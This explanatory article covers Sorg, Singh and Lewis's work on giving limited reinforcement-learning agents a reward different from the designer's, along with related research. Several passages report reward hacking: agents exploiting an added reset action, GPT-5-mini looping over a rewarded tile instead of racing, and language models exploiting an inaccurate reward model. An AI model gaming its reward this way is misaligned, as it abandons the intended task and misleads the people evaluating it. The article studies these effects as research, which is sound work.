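# Sorg, Singh and Lewis on giving limited agents a reward different from the designer's

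## One reward to judge the agent, another to guide it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward. At each time step the agent observes its environment and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The reward function assigns a number to what has happened. The agent tries to maximize its return, the reward it accumulates over time. The return may be a sum over some number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum, in which a reward $n$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every situation, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

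Some agents find a policy by planning. They build a transition model, an estimate of what each action leads to, and use it to compute the action value Q: the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. An agent that looks $H$ steps ahead computes

$$Q_H(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{H-1}(s',a')\big],\qquad Q_0=0,$$

where $\hat T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The number $H$ is the planning depth. Other agents do without a model. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, keeps a table of Q values and after every step moves one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward $R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

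Textbook problems come with a reward function. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, pointed out that this function both expresses what the designer wants, and so is used to judge the agent, and guides the agent's learning and planning. In a chess program, these two purposes can call for different rewards. The designer wants wins, but a reward for winning arrives only once a game, so planning for it takes a lot of computation and learning from it is hard. An extra reward for capturing the queen may produce a program that wins more often, even though the designer doesn't value capturing queens for its own sake.

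Jonathan Sorg presented this work in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, supervised by the computer scientist Satinder Singh and the psychologist Richard Lewis. The three proposed using two reward functions. The designer's reward, $R_O$, which they call the objective reward, is used to judge the agent. The agent tries to maximize its own reward, $R$, which the designer is free to choose.

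The idea began with animals, whose success is measured by fitness but who pursue whatever their inherited reward systems favor. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) drew this comparison in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, with evolution in the designer's role. Their simulated creatures gained fitness only by eating, and could not eat while thirsty. Of 3,240 candidate rewards, every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalized thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 article with Sorg among its authors, Singh, Lewis and colleagues wrote the idea as an equation and tested it on agents that had to open boxes to find food. In one version, no food appeared for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward still favored opening boxes during that time, so the agent already knew how to open them when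 food appeared.

### The optimal reward problem

Sorg put a human designer back in evolution's place, with one environment to design for. The designer's task is then to find

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E\big[U_{R_O}(h)\ \big|\ h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\big].$$

$G(R)$ is the agent running with reward $R$, $M$ is the environment, and $h$ is the history of observations and actions produced when the agent acts in the environment. $U_{R_O}(h)$ is the return of that history under the designer's reward $R_O$, and $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider. A candidate $R$ is judged only by the behavior it produces, regardless of whether it resembles $R_O$.

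If $R_O$ is itself in $\mathcal R$, an agent with $R^*$ does at least as well, by the designer's measure, as the same agent with $R_O$, because $R^*$ is the best reward in the set by that measure. This holds even if the agent discounts future reward and the designer does not. The two rewards may tie, however, and an agent that can already maximize $R_O$ has nothing to gain. The guarantee also doesn't help the designer find $R^*$. To score a single candidate, the designer has to run the agent in the environment many times and average the results. Singh, Lewis and their co-authors considered finding the exact optimum usually intractable, and settled for a good reward from a near-exhaustive search of a small set.

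Rewards found in this way can perform worse than expected. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards that help agents learn small grid tasks, such as fetching a key to open a door. The candidates added reward for generic events, like seeing a new view or picking something up, to the task's own reward. One of the two search methods produced three finalists, and all three scored lower when Metoyer retrained agents with fresh random seeds. The leader's score, an average success rate over training, fell from 0.707 to 0.587, as one would expect when winners are picked on noisy scores. Metoyer's final choice of reward did help, even on a task outside the search. But when Metoyer added an action that reset the agent's internal needs, the agent could collect reward without making progress on the task. The average success rate on the key-and-door task then dropped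 from 0.829 to 0.136, worse than with the task's reward alone. The expectation in the equation covers only histories in $M$, so its guarantee doesn't extend to an environment with an added action.

### Fish or bait

Sorg's first worked example is a 6-by-6 grid with an endless supply of worms in the top right corner, an endless supply of fish in the bottom right, and barriers to walk around. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. It can eat worms on the spot, but to eat a fish it must first carry a worm to the fish. $R_O$ is 0.04 for each worm eaten and 1.0 for each fish, and the designer's return is the sum over a fixed number of steps, the horizon. Sorg repeated the experiment for horizons from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000.

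The agent is a Q-learner with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Its Q-table starts at zero, and it acts at random one time in ten. A candidate $R$ consists of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for all other times. Sorg tried 39 values for each, which makes 59,319 combinations, including $R_O$.

A reward found by search might outperform $R_O$ only because $R_O$, as written, suits this learner badly. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the designer's ranking of histories unchanged, but it shifts the discounted sums that the agent estimates by $c/(1-\gamma)$, or $100c$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the agent's table starts at zero, a negative $c$ makes actions it has tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores more. Sorg therefore compared the best $R$ at each horizon with the best shifted version of $R_O$. Sorg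 acknowledged that shifting is not the only way to re-encode the designer's preferences, but it strongly affects a Q-learner.

Averaged over 200 runs, the searched reward outperforms the best shifted $R_O$ at every horizon. Its lead is small up to 25,000 steps, then grows sharply at 26,000, when the best $R$ switches the agent from worms to fish. The best shifted $R_O$ causes the same switch only at around 40,000 steps, and beyond that point the searched reward stays ahead by about 450 in total return.

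Two learning curves explain the timing. With the reward that is best for 25,000 steps, the agent soon finds the worms and stays there, earning 0.04 a step, or at most 1,000 over 25,000 steps. With the reward that is best for 26,000 steps, the agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. After that it earns faster than the worm eater, and its total is higher by step 26,000.

The best reward $R$ changes with the agent's horizon. For horizons below 12,000 steps, which are too short to learn fishing, the best $R$ gives a small reward for worms and none for fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, and the best $R$ gives a large reward for worms and *penalizes* fish. Although the designer values one fish as much as 25 worms, the agent that serves the designer best in this range is one that avoids fish. From 26,000 steps on, the signs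 reverse, with a large reward for fish and a heavy penalty for worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait on the way.

The right reward also depends on the learner. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, the switch to fishing came at longer horizons, since each random action on the way to the fish could lead the agent to eat the bait. Sorg fixed the learning and exploration rates in the main comparison, so a designer who tuned those instead might close some of the gap. The 2009 and 2010 experiments partly address this concern, because they used the best learning and exploration rates from a coarse grid for every reward, and rewards other than fitness still did better. However, all of these searches used a simulator of the same world the agent would act in.

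### When the designer's own reward is in doubt

All of these comparisons use $R_O$ as the measure of success. In the dissertation, Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and leaves the problem of eliciting them to other research. That problem is familiar in practice. For example, a first attempt at a reward for a self-driving car might punish crashes and reward arrival but include no penalty for driving on the shoulder, so the car drives there. Solving the optimal reward problem would not fix this omission, because the search would choose whichever $R$ led the agent to score highest on the same incomplete $R_O$.

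Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, dropped the assumption. They took over the reward design problem from Singh and Sorg, but made the designer the limited party, someone who makes mistakes when writing a reward. On this view the written reward $R$ is evidence about $R_O$, which the agent does not know and has to infer. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. In the notation used above,

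$$P(R\mid R_O,M)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(\beta\ \mathbb E[U_{R_O}(h)\mid h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle]\big).$$

The expectation in the exponent is the same quantity that the optimal reward problem maximizes. $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. When $\beta$ is zero, the written reward carries no information, and as $\beta$ grows, the designer comes closer to writing $R^*$. Bayes' rule then converts this model of the designer into a probability for each possible $R_O$. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so they approximated it.

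Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer imagines a robot crossing dirt and grass to reach a target, and writes a reward for those terrains. The test map is 5% lava. The training maps had no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava would have led to the same behavior in training as one that favors it, and the written reward leaves the value of lava open. The robot samples plausible $R_O$s and plans for the worst of them, which mostly keeps it off the lava. It enters lava less often than a robot that takes the written reward literally. This advantage remained when the robot had no lava sensor and saw terrain only through 50 raw features, although every method did worse when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier. They acknowledge that planning for the worst would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They also used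 only linear rewards and a simple model of the designer's errors.

Later researchers have mostly asked the designer for more evidence. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues asked the designer to choose between reward functions, and selected the questions whose answers would be most informative. Their method did substantially better than the 2017 method in test environments, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on it. In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2017 paper, described a wider shift from defining rewards to learning them from human feedback, first in robotics and then in language models.

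In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) propose a more recent method that keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction. They object that Inverse Reward Design assumes the written reward already leads to near-optimal behavior, which the written rewards in their benchmarks do not. Their method trains an agent on the written reward, collects preferences between its behavior and that of a reference policy, and learns the correction from those preferences. The correction mainly affects events that the written reward overrates. The method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, though the preferences came from a simulated judge.

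Several papers from 2026 start from an $R_O$ that the agent cannot see. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats it as a random variable, too complex for anyone to write down exactly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* lists Inverse Reward Design as an earlier remedy but trains the agent against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. *RDA* is closest to the 2009 formulation. It also searches for the reward whose resulting policy scores highest, but its score measures how well behavior matches an instruction, such as a text or a video.

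In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small text worlds where the visible reward differs from a hidden score for the intended behavior. In a boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores. Part of the problem was that the prompts did not state the goal. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45. Sorg's fish-avoiding agent also pursued a reward other than $R_O$, but Sorg had chosen that reward by measuring the result under $R_O$, which a designer can do only if they can compute $R_O$.

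## Which limits a different reward can make up for

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that a reward other than $R_O$ helps when an agent is "bounded", meaning that something limits it, such as too little computing power to plan far ahead. They also argued that the kind of limit determines which reward will help.

Sorg pointed out that it is not obvious why a different reward would help a limited agent, because an agent that is bad at maximizing the designer's reward $R_O$ will usually be bad at maximizing other rewards too. The designer needs a reward that the agent can pursue well despite its limits and that leads to behavior that scores well under $R_O$.

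### The performance gap

Let $\Theta$ be the set of agents the designer can afford to build, and $\bar\Theta$ the set of all possible agents, meaning every rule for turning a history into an action. Let $J(\Theta,R)$ be the highest expected return, under $R_O$, of any agent in $\Theta$ that pursues $R$. For many environments, the claim is that

$$J(\Theta,R_O)\;<\;J(\Theta,R^*)\;\le\;J(\bar\Theta,R_O)\;=\;J(\bar\Theta,R^*).$$

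The difference between $J(\bar\Theta,R_O)$ and $J(\Theta,R_O)$ is the performance gap, the return that the designer loses because of the limits. Mitigation means recovering part of this loss by changing the reward. The equality on the right follows from the definitions, because the best unlimited agent with $R_O$ already earns the most possible under $R_O$, and a new reward cannot improve on that. The strict inequality on the left is an empirical claim.

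Testing it exactly would require searching through every agent the designer could build with the available resources. Sorg and his supervisors instead took one agent at a time and compared the designer's reward, $R_O$, with the best reward they could find for that agent. Their comparisons therefore leave open whether a better-tuned agent could have done as well with $R_O$.

### Planning that stops too early

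Their test world is a 3-by-3 grid whose walls divide the rows into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. $R_O$ is 1 for each worm eaten. The designer's return is the average $R_O$ per step over an unlimited run, so it doesn't matter how fast the agent learns.

The agent sees its own location, the worm's location and whether it is hungry. It builds its transition model by counting how often each action led to each outcome, and it never needs to look more than 8 steps ahead. If it plans fewer steps ahead than that and the worm is out of range, every action has zero value under $R_O$, and the agent picks one at random.

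To give the agent something better to do, Sorg and colleagues added a recency feature:

$$R(s,a)=\beta_O\,\phi_O(s)+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $\phi_O$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$. The recency feature is 0 for an action taken one step ago, 0.5 for two steps ago and 0.9 for ten. With $\beta_O=1$ and $\beta_c=0$, the formula gives $R_O$. With a positive $\beta_c$, an agent that can't see a path to the worm moves to places it hasn't visited lately. It searches the corridors systematically as a result, and gets within range of the worm sooner than it would by moving randomly.

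Sorg, Singh and Lewis searched for the best pair of reward weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested each pair for 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials. At depth 0 the agent acts at random whatever its reward, so changing the reward could not help. From depth 8 on, the designer's reward, $R_O$, already led to optimal behavior. At the depths in between, the new reward helped a great deal. At some of them, the agent did at least as well as an agent that used $R_O$ and planned two steps further ahead. They expect a similar pattern for other limits, with the largest benefit at some intermediate level.

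### Missing information and wrong models

In a second experiment, the agent had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it saw the worm only when standing on the same square. It also treated its current observation as a complete description of the world, so it had no memory of where it had already looked. With the designer's reward, $R_O$, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, while an agent acting at random ate 0.0060. Its model predicted that food might be nearby even when its history showed otherwise, and it kept searching the same place.

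With the best recency reward, the same agent ate 0.0745 worms per step, or one about every 13 steps. An agent that needed more computation, because it kept track of where the worm could still be, ate 0.1153, or one about every 9 steps. The recency feature helps because it depends on the agent's history, which the model leaves out, so it in effect gives the agent a crude memory of where it has been. The best weights were 0.989 for recency and 0.147 for eating. Sorg explained that the recency feature had to outweigh the model's false predictions as well as encourage exploration.

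Two more worlds test agents whose model is wrong in one place. In the Dark Room world, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and a dark room in the middle covers two squares that the agent can't tell apart. With $R_O$, the agent keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts it will sometimes come out on the other side. In the Windy world, a fan in the bottom-middle square usually blows the agent away from the worm. The model assumes the agent's movement doesn't depend on where the worm is, so with $R_O$ the agent keeps pushing into the wind although the long way around is quicker.

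For these worlds, Sorg and his co-authors added a feature that measures model error. For each possible outcome of an action, the agent keeps a running average $\rho$ of its prediction errors:

$$\rho\leftarrow\rho+0.1\,(\delta-\rho),\qquad \delta=\begin{cases}1-\hat T & \text{if the outcome occurred}\\ -\hat T & \text{if it did not,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat T$ is the probability that the model assigned to that outcome. The feature is the average of $\rho^2$ over the parts of the observation. If the model is right, the errors cancel out even when the world is noisy. For example, if a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model has learned this, the error is 0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, which averages to zero. The feature can therefore distinguish a wrong model from mere randomness, and a negative weight on it keeps the agent away from places it models badly.

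However, a new agent models every place badly, so this penalty alone could stop it from learning. They therefore also included a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, which shrinks as $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ tries.

The best rewards raised the average from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step in the Dark Room world and from 0.0335 to 0.0806 in the Windy world. In both, the reward led the agent to take the long way around the trouble spot but didn't correct the fault in its model. Its results were close to those of the best agent that avoids the trouble spot, 0.0903 and 0.0826. The Dark Room result is probably not the best possible, since an agent that remembered which side it came in by could walk through the room.

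### Learning that is slow or biased

Sorg and his co-authors built all of these grid worlds to bring out particular limits. Their fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test problem designed by others. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent must swing the arm's tip above a line by applying torque at the middle joint. $R_O$ is −1 per step until the tip crosses the line, and the designer counts the total steps over 50 attempts.

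The agent is a Q-learner, but joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it can't keep a table entry for every state. It divides each dimension into $k$ bins and estimates values from those. Both the learning method and the coarse bins limit it. $R_O$ is also the same for every step before success, so the agent can't use it to distinguish a promising swing from a useless one. It can use the height of the tip for this. Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards of the form $\beta_E+\beta_h h$, where the height $h$ runs from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5.

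The best reward was about $-0.1+h$ at every resolution. It helped at all of them except $k=2$, where the value estimates were too crude for the agent to make use of height. From many starting resolutions, changing the reward improved results more than tuning the resolution did. Such a reward suits a limited learner better than a skilled one. It is positive whenever $h$ is above 0.1, so an agent skilled enough to hold the tip just under the line could collect reward indefinitely without finishing.

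A later result shows that a different reward can, in principle, correct an error built into the learning method. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction they estimate will raise the return. The exact gradient of a discounted return gives step $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$, but common versions leave this factor out, which biases the policy they learn. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that if the set of rewards is rich enough, some reward and discount factor make the biased update equal the exact one. Their framework, which they say was inspired by Singh's work on optimal rewards, blends the designer's reward with extra hints and adjusts the blend according to the return the resulting policy earns under the designer's reward. The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but does not guarantee that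 the framework will find it.

### An exploration bonus with a guarantee

The features above came from intuition and their weights from search. In his dissertation, Sorg also derived a reward from theory, for an agent that starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Ideally, the agent would account for how each future observation will change its beliefs, but computing this is usually infeasible. It can reduce the computation by averaging the possible worlds into one mean model and planning as if it will learn nothing more, but then it sees no value in exploring.

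Sorg's remedy is a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a)+\beta_T\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s'}\sigma_T^2(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

$\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the reward, and $\sigma_T$ is the same for each transition probability. Both shrink as the agent learns, however random the world is. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity is rarely many standard deviations from its mean, so a large enough bonus makes the agent overestimate the value of what it doesn't know, which keeps it from neglecting options that might turn out to be good. Sorg proved that, with high probability, such an agent acts near-optimally in all but a limited number of steps, and that this limit depends on the agent's initial beliefs. For example, if the agent knows that the world is deterministic, trying each action once in each state is enough to learn what that action does.

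Sorg tested the variance bonus in Hunt the Wumpus, a game set in a 4-by-4 cave with deadly pits and a monster, where the agent has one arrow and one life. The agent can use a smell or a breeze in one square to learn about neighboring squares. It earned 0.508 per game with the variance bonus, compared with 0.266 without a bonus and 0.293 with one that only counted how often it had tried each action. The variance bonus rewards actions the agent is uncertain about, rather than any action it hasn't tried. Sorg chose the bonus's weight by search. The best weight is usually much smaller than the one the theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version that works best in practice.

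### Rewards fitted to one agent and one world

The approach loses much of its practical appeal if the designer has to find a new reward for every agent and every world. As a first check on this, Sorg and colleagues swapped the rewards from the Dark Room and Windy worlds. They also tried a rounded version, with weights of 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for novelty.

| Reward | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy, worms per step |
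|---|---|---|
| $R_O$ | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |

All three rewards worked well in both worlds, so the exact weights hardly mattered. The features refer only to eating and to the agent's own experience and errors, not to anything specific like a fan or a dark room. But Sorg, Singh and Lewis called this evidence small and preliminary. The agent was the same throughout, and in both worlds it needed to avoid one bad spot. A harder test would be a world where the only path to food leads through a place the agent models badly.

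Changing the agent can matter much more. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, reused the 2009 world in which a creature can't eat while thirsty. They trained Q-learners on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agent spent without hunger. Then they changed the discount factor $\gamma$ or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward kept the agent fed for about 94,000 steps of training with $\gamma=0.8$, but about 13,000 with $\gamma=0.99$.

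Each ranking used ten runs per reward, and noise in those runs would lower the correlations. But when Sorg, Singh and Lewis repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times, the differences remained. Comparing four learning algorithms on 107 rewards gave similarly weak correlations, from −0.08 to 0.25.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. Of the 22 whose attempts could be checked for overfitting, 15 submitted a reward that did much worse than another they had tried when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test did not account for the algorithm each person had chosen, so the submitted reward may still have been the right one for that person's own agent.

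They studied only one task, and they build on the 2009 paper without citing Sorg. Still, their results fit his claim that the best reward depends on the agent, and show how strong this dependence can be. They recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, which matches his separation of $R_O$ from $R$. A designer who changes the algorithm would then keep the first definition and search again for the second.

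There is also evidence that rewards can carry over to new agents. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues, including Singh, trained a neural network to produce an agent's reward from the agent's whole history. They trained it on many agent lifetimes, each starting with a new random policy and a task drawn from a set, and scored it by the return under the task's own reward over the entire lifetime. In small grid worlds, the learned rewards still worked for different kinds of learning agents and when the effects of actions changed, whereas trained policies did not transfer well. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward specifies what to achieve and leaves each agent to learn how. It probably also helped that they had optimized the reward over many starting policies and tasks.

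Language models provide a more recent example of a reward that suits one learner and not another. Developers often train them with a reward model, a program that has learned from human preferences how to score answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how fast such training raises the true reward, which plays the role of $R_O$. They proved that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks those answers perfectly.

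Language models differ in which answers they are likely to produce. In a proof by Razin and colleagues, two reward models each give a high score to a different good answer. A language model that almost never produces the first answer learns very slowly from the reward model that favors it, but can learn quickly from the other. The proof uses a simplified kind of policy, but experiments with real language models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same dependence on the language model. Of four publicly available reward models, the one that led to the highest true reward varied from one language model to another. Razin and colleagues relate their question to earlier research on reward shaping and do not cite Sorg, but their result closely parallels his work on bounded agents.

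They also found a case where training on $R_O$ was not the fastest way to raise it. To measure the true reward, they used a strong reward model in place of human judgment. Over the first couple of passes through the training data, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more when it trained on a less accurate reward that separated its answers more widely than when it trained on the true reward. With longer training on an inaccurate reward, however, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall, because the language model learned to exploit the inaccurate reward's errors.

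## Learning the reward while the agent acts: the PGRD algorithm

Most of the rewards described so far came from exhaustive search. Sorg lists its drawbacks: the number of candidates grows quickly as the designer adds features, no run uses what the agent experienced in earlier ones, and the search does not use what the designer knows about how the agent works.

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis proposed Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), an algorithm that improves the reward during a single run of the agent. A planning agent turns a reward into behavior by a fixed procedure, so the numbers in its reward function determine its policy. A policy-gradient method can therefore adjust those numbers to raise the designer's return without changing the planner.

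### One cycle of the algorithm

The agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $s$ is what the agent currently observes and $\theta$ holds the weights. Features may depend on the agent's history, as the recency feature does. At every time step:

1. The agent plans to depth $d$ with its current reward, computing $Q_d(s,a)$ by the same recursion as before but starting from $Q_0=R$.
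2. It draws an action from the soft-max distribution $\mu(a)=e^{\tau Q(a)}/\sum_b e^{\tau Q(b)}$, which gives better actions a higher probability.
3. It acts, and the designer's reward $r=R_O$ arrives.
4. It updates a trace $z$, a fading record of its recent choices:
$$z\leftarrow \xi z+\tau\Big[\nabla_\theta Q(a)-\sum_b\mu(b)\,\nabla_\theta Q(b)\Big].$$
5. It changes the weights by $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha(rz-\lambda\theta)$.

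The soft-max makes gradients possible, because if the agent always took the best action, a small change in the reward would usually not change its behavior. The constant $\tau$ is called the temperature, although in this formula a higher value makes the choice *less* random.

The bracket in step 4 is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the chosen action more likely. It subtracts the probability-weighted average gradient over all actions from the gradient for the chosen action. The formula here follows *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), by Sorg, Singh and Lewis; the version printed in the 2010 paper lacks the weights $\mu(b)$.

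To compute the bracket, the agent needs to know how its action values depend on the reward weights. The calculation follows the same tree as planning:

$$\nabla_\theta Q_d(s,a)=\nabla_\theta R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla_\theta Q_{d-1}(s',b^*),\qquad \nabla_\theta Q_0=\nabla_\theta R,$$

where $b^*$ is the best action in $s'$ according to $Q_{d-1}$. Because $R$ is a weighted sum, $\nabla_\theta R$ is just the list of features. The gradient of $Q$ is therefore the discounted amount of each feature that the agent expects to meet if it follows its plan. Computing it adds a cost proportional to the number of features. The tree itself grows exponentially with depth, with or without PGRD.

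For example, suppose the agent looks one step ahead and has two actions, one leading to state $x$ and the other to state $y$. Each state has its own learned reward, and both start at 0. Let $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, with $\xi$ and $\lambda$ set to 0. Both actions have value 0, so the agent picks each with probability 0.5. Suppose it goes to $x$ and receives $R_O=1$. The gradient of the chosen action's value is $(0.9,\,0)$ and the average over both actions is $(0.45,\,0.45)$, so the difference is $(0.45,\,-0.45)$. Multiplying this difference by $r$ and $\alpha$ gives the update, which changes the reward for $x$ to 0.045 and the reward for $y$ to −0.045. The action values are now 0.0405 and −0.0405, and the probability of choosing $x$ rises from 0.50 to about 0.52.

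The reward for $x$ went up only because a higher value makes a successful choice more likely. The new value is not an estimate of $R_O$, which was 1. If $R_O$ were 1 in both states, the first update would be as likely to favor $y$ as $x$, and nothing would change on average.

In longer tasks, the trace links a reward to the decisions that led to it. When the agent eats a worm, $z$ still contains the moves that took it down the corridor, scaled down by a factor of $\xi$ for each step since. The term $\lambda\theta$ pulls the weights toward zero, which keeps them from growing without limit.

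### What the convergence theorem promises

Sorg and colleagues proved that the reward weights converge to a set of stable points if the step size $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate and $\lambda$ is positive. Such a point is typically a local optimum of the designer's return, so small changes to the reward don't increase that return, but a very different reward might. The stable points are those of an approximate gradient, which is close to the true gradient when $\xi$ is near 1.

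The theorem assumes a fixed transition model and a finite number of states, including the states of the agent's memory. The agent's long-run behavior must not depend on where it starts, whatever the reward. That excludes a world where one early choice permanently locks the agent into one of two separate regions. The run must also never reach an exact tie between plans where the gradient doesn't exist.

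The experiments did not meet these conditions. The step size stayed constant, $\lambda$ was 0 (Sorg and his co-authors capped the weights instead), and in two of the four experiments the agent learned its model while acting. Sorg notes that recency features also break the assumption of finite memory. So the evidence that PGRD works in practice comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

The proof builds on OLPOMDP, a policy-gradient method that Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter published in 2000. PGRD reduces to OLPOMDP at planning depth 0, where $Q_0=R$. The agent then doesn't use its model, and the "reward" is a score for each action that feeds into the soft-max. The experiments can therefore test whether planning improves on OLPOMDP, as well as whether learning a reward improves on $R_O$.

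### Four experiments

Three of the experiments use a version of the corridor world with the worm in which moves now fail one time in ten. The agent never needs to plan deeper than depth 6, compared with 8 before. The depth falls by one because the agent now receives $R_O$ as soon as it eats, and by another one because this paper sets $Q_0=R$ rather than 0, so its depth 6 is depth 7 in the earlier count. Every experiment compares the learning agent with the same agent without reward learning.

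In the first experiment, the agent saw everything and learned a correct model, so its only limit was a shallow planning depth. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tried two kinds of reward. One was a table with a separate entry for each observation and action, and its 324 entries were far too many for exhaustive search. The other had only a few features, mainly $R_O$ and recency. Deeper planners did better than shallow ones. PGRD did significantly better than the agent that kept $R_O$ at every depth below 6, but at depth 6 there was no room for improvement.

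With the table, agents at all planning depths approached the best possible return within 5,000 steps. Agents with the compact reward reached that level faster at depths 3 to 5, but never reached it at depths 0 to 2. A few well-chosen features speed up learning if the agent can plan far enough ahead to use them.

The second experiment gave the agent a wrong model that had no walls between the corridors. Learning became more than ten times slower. Deeper planning made it slower still, and the depth-0 agent, which ignores the model, learned fastest. All the agents eventually reached the optimum, because the table of rewards was flexible enough to compensate for the model's errors. They had to start from small random rewards, since starting from $R_O$ led to very poor exploration. Sorg later described this as a general weakness of PGRD, which has no systematic way to explore because it follows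 its current policy and learns from whatever happens.

In the third experiment, the agent could again see the worm only when standing on it. Planning with $R_O$ once more did worse than not planning, but with PGRD and recency features, planning helped. The fourth experiment used Acrobot, the two-part swinging arm, with a perfect model but too many states to plan far enough. PGRD improved the return at planning depths 0 and 6, and the return was higher at depth 6.

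These curves show learning within one run, but Sorg and his co-authors chose the step size and trace decay separately for each depth by trying many combinations. A designer with only one run would have to guess these values.

### Why not optimize the policy directly?

At depth 0, PGRD adjusts the policy without any planning, and this was the fastest option when the model was wrong. One could reasonably ask why a designer should use a reward and a planner at all.

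Part of the answer is a theorem that learning a reward needn't rule out any policy. Let $C(s,a)$ be any set of action scores that a soft-max policy might use, and set

$$R(s,a)=C(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}C(s',a').$$

An agent that plans without a depth limit then computes $Q=C$ exactly, because the formula subtracts what planning will add back. For example, if an action should score 2 and leads to a state whose best score is 1, discounted to 0.9, then its reward is $2-0.9=1.1$, and planning adds the 0.9 back. This works for any model, however wrong, as long as $R$ has a free entry for every observation and action. Sorg and colleagues say the proof extends easily to limited depths.

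The theorem shows that the designer can control the agent's policy through a reward without losing anything, but this may have no advantage over adjusting the policy directly, which could reach the same policies with the same number of parameters.

Sorg returned to this question at the end of the dissertation, where he compared his approach with "bounded optimality", a standard that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in 1995. A bounded-optimal agent is the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. Sorg concedes that the best of all such programs does at least as well as the best one that maximizes a reward. But by the theorem, a planner with a suitable reward can imitate any of these programs, so he argues that searching only over rewards need not make the agent perform worse.

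He then argues that rewards have their own advantage, which is that they let the designer choose how much to leave to the agent. A reward of 0 for following a particular policy and −1 for departing from it produces that policy whatever the agent's model. A reward of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere leaves the route entirely to the agent. With the goal reward, an agent that moves to a new environment and learns a new model will plan a new route. A fixed policy would not adjust, although it works immediately, without planning or learning.

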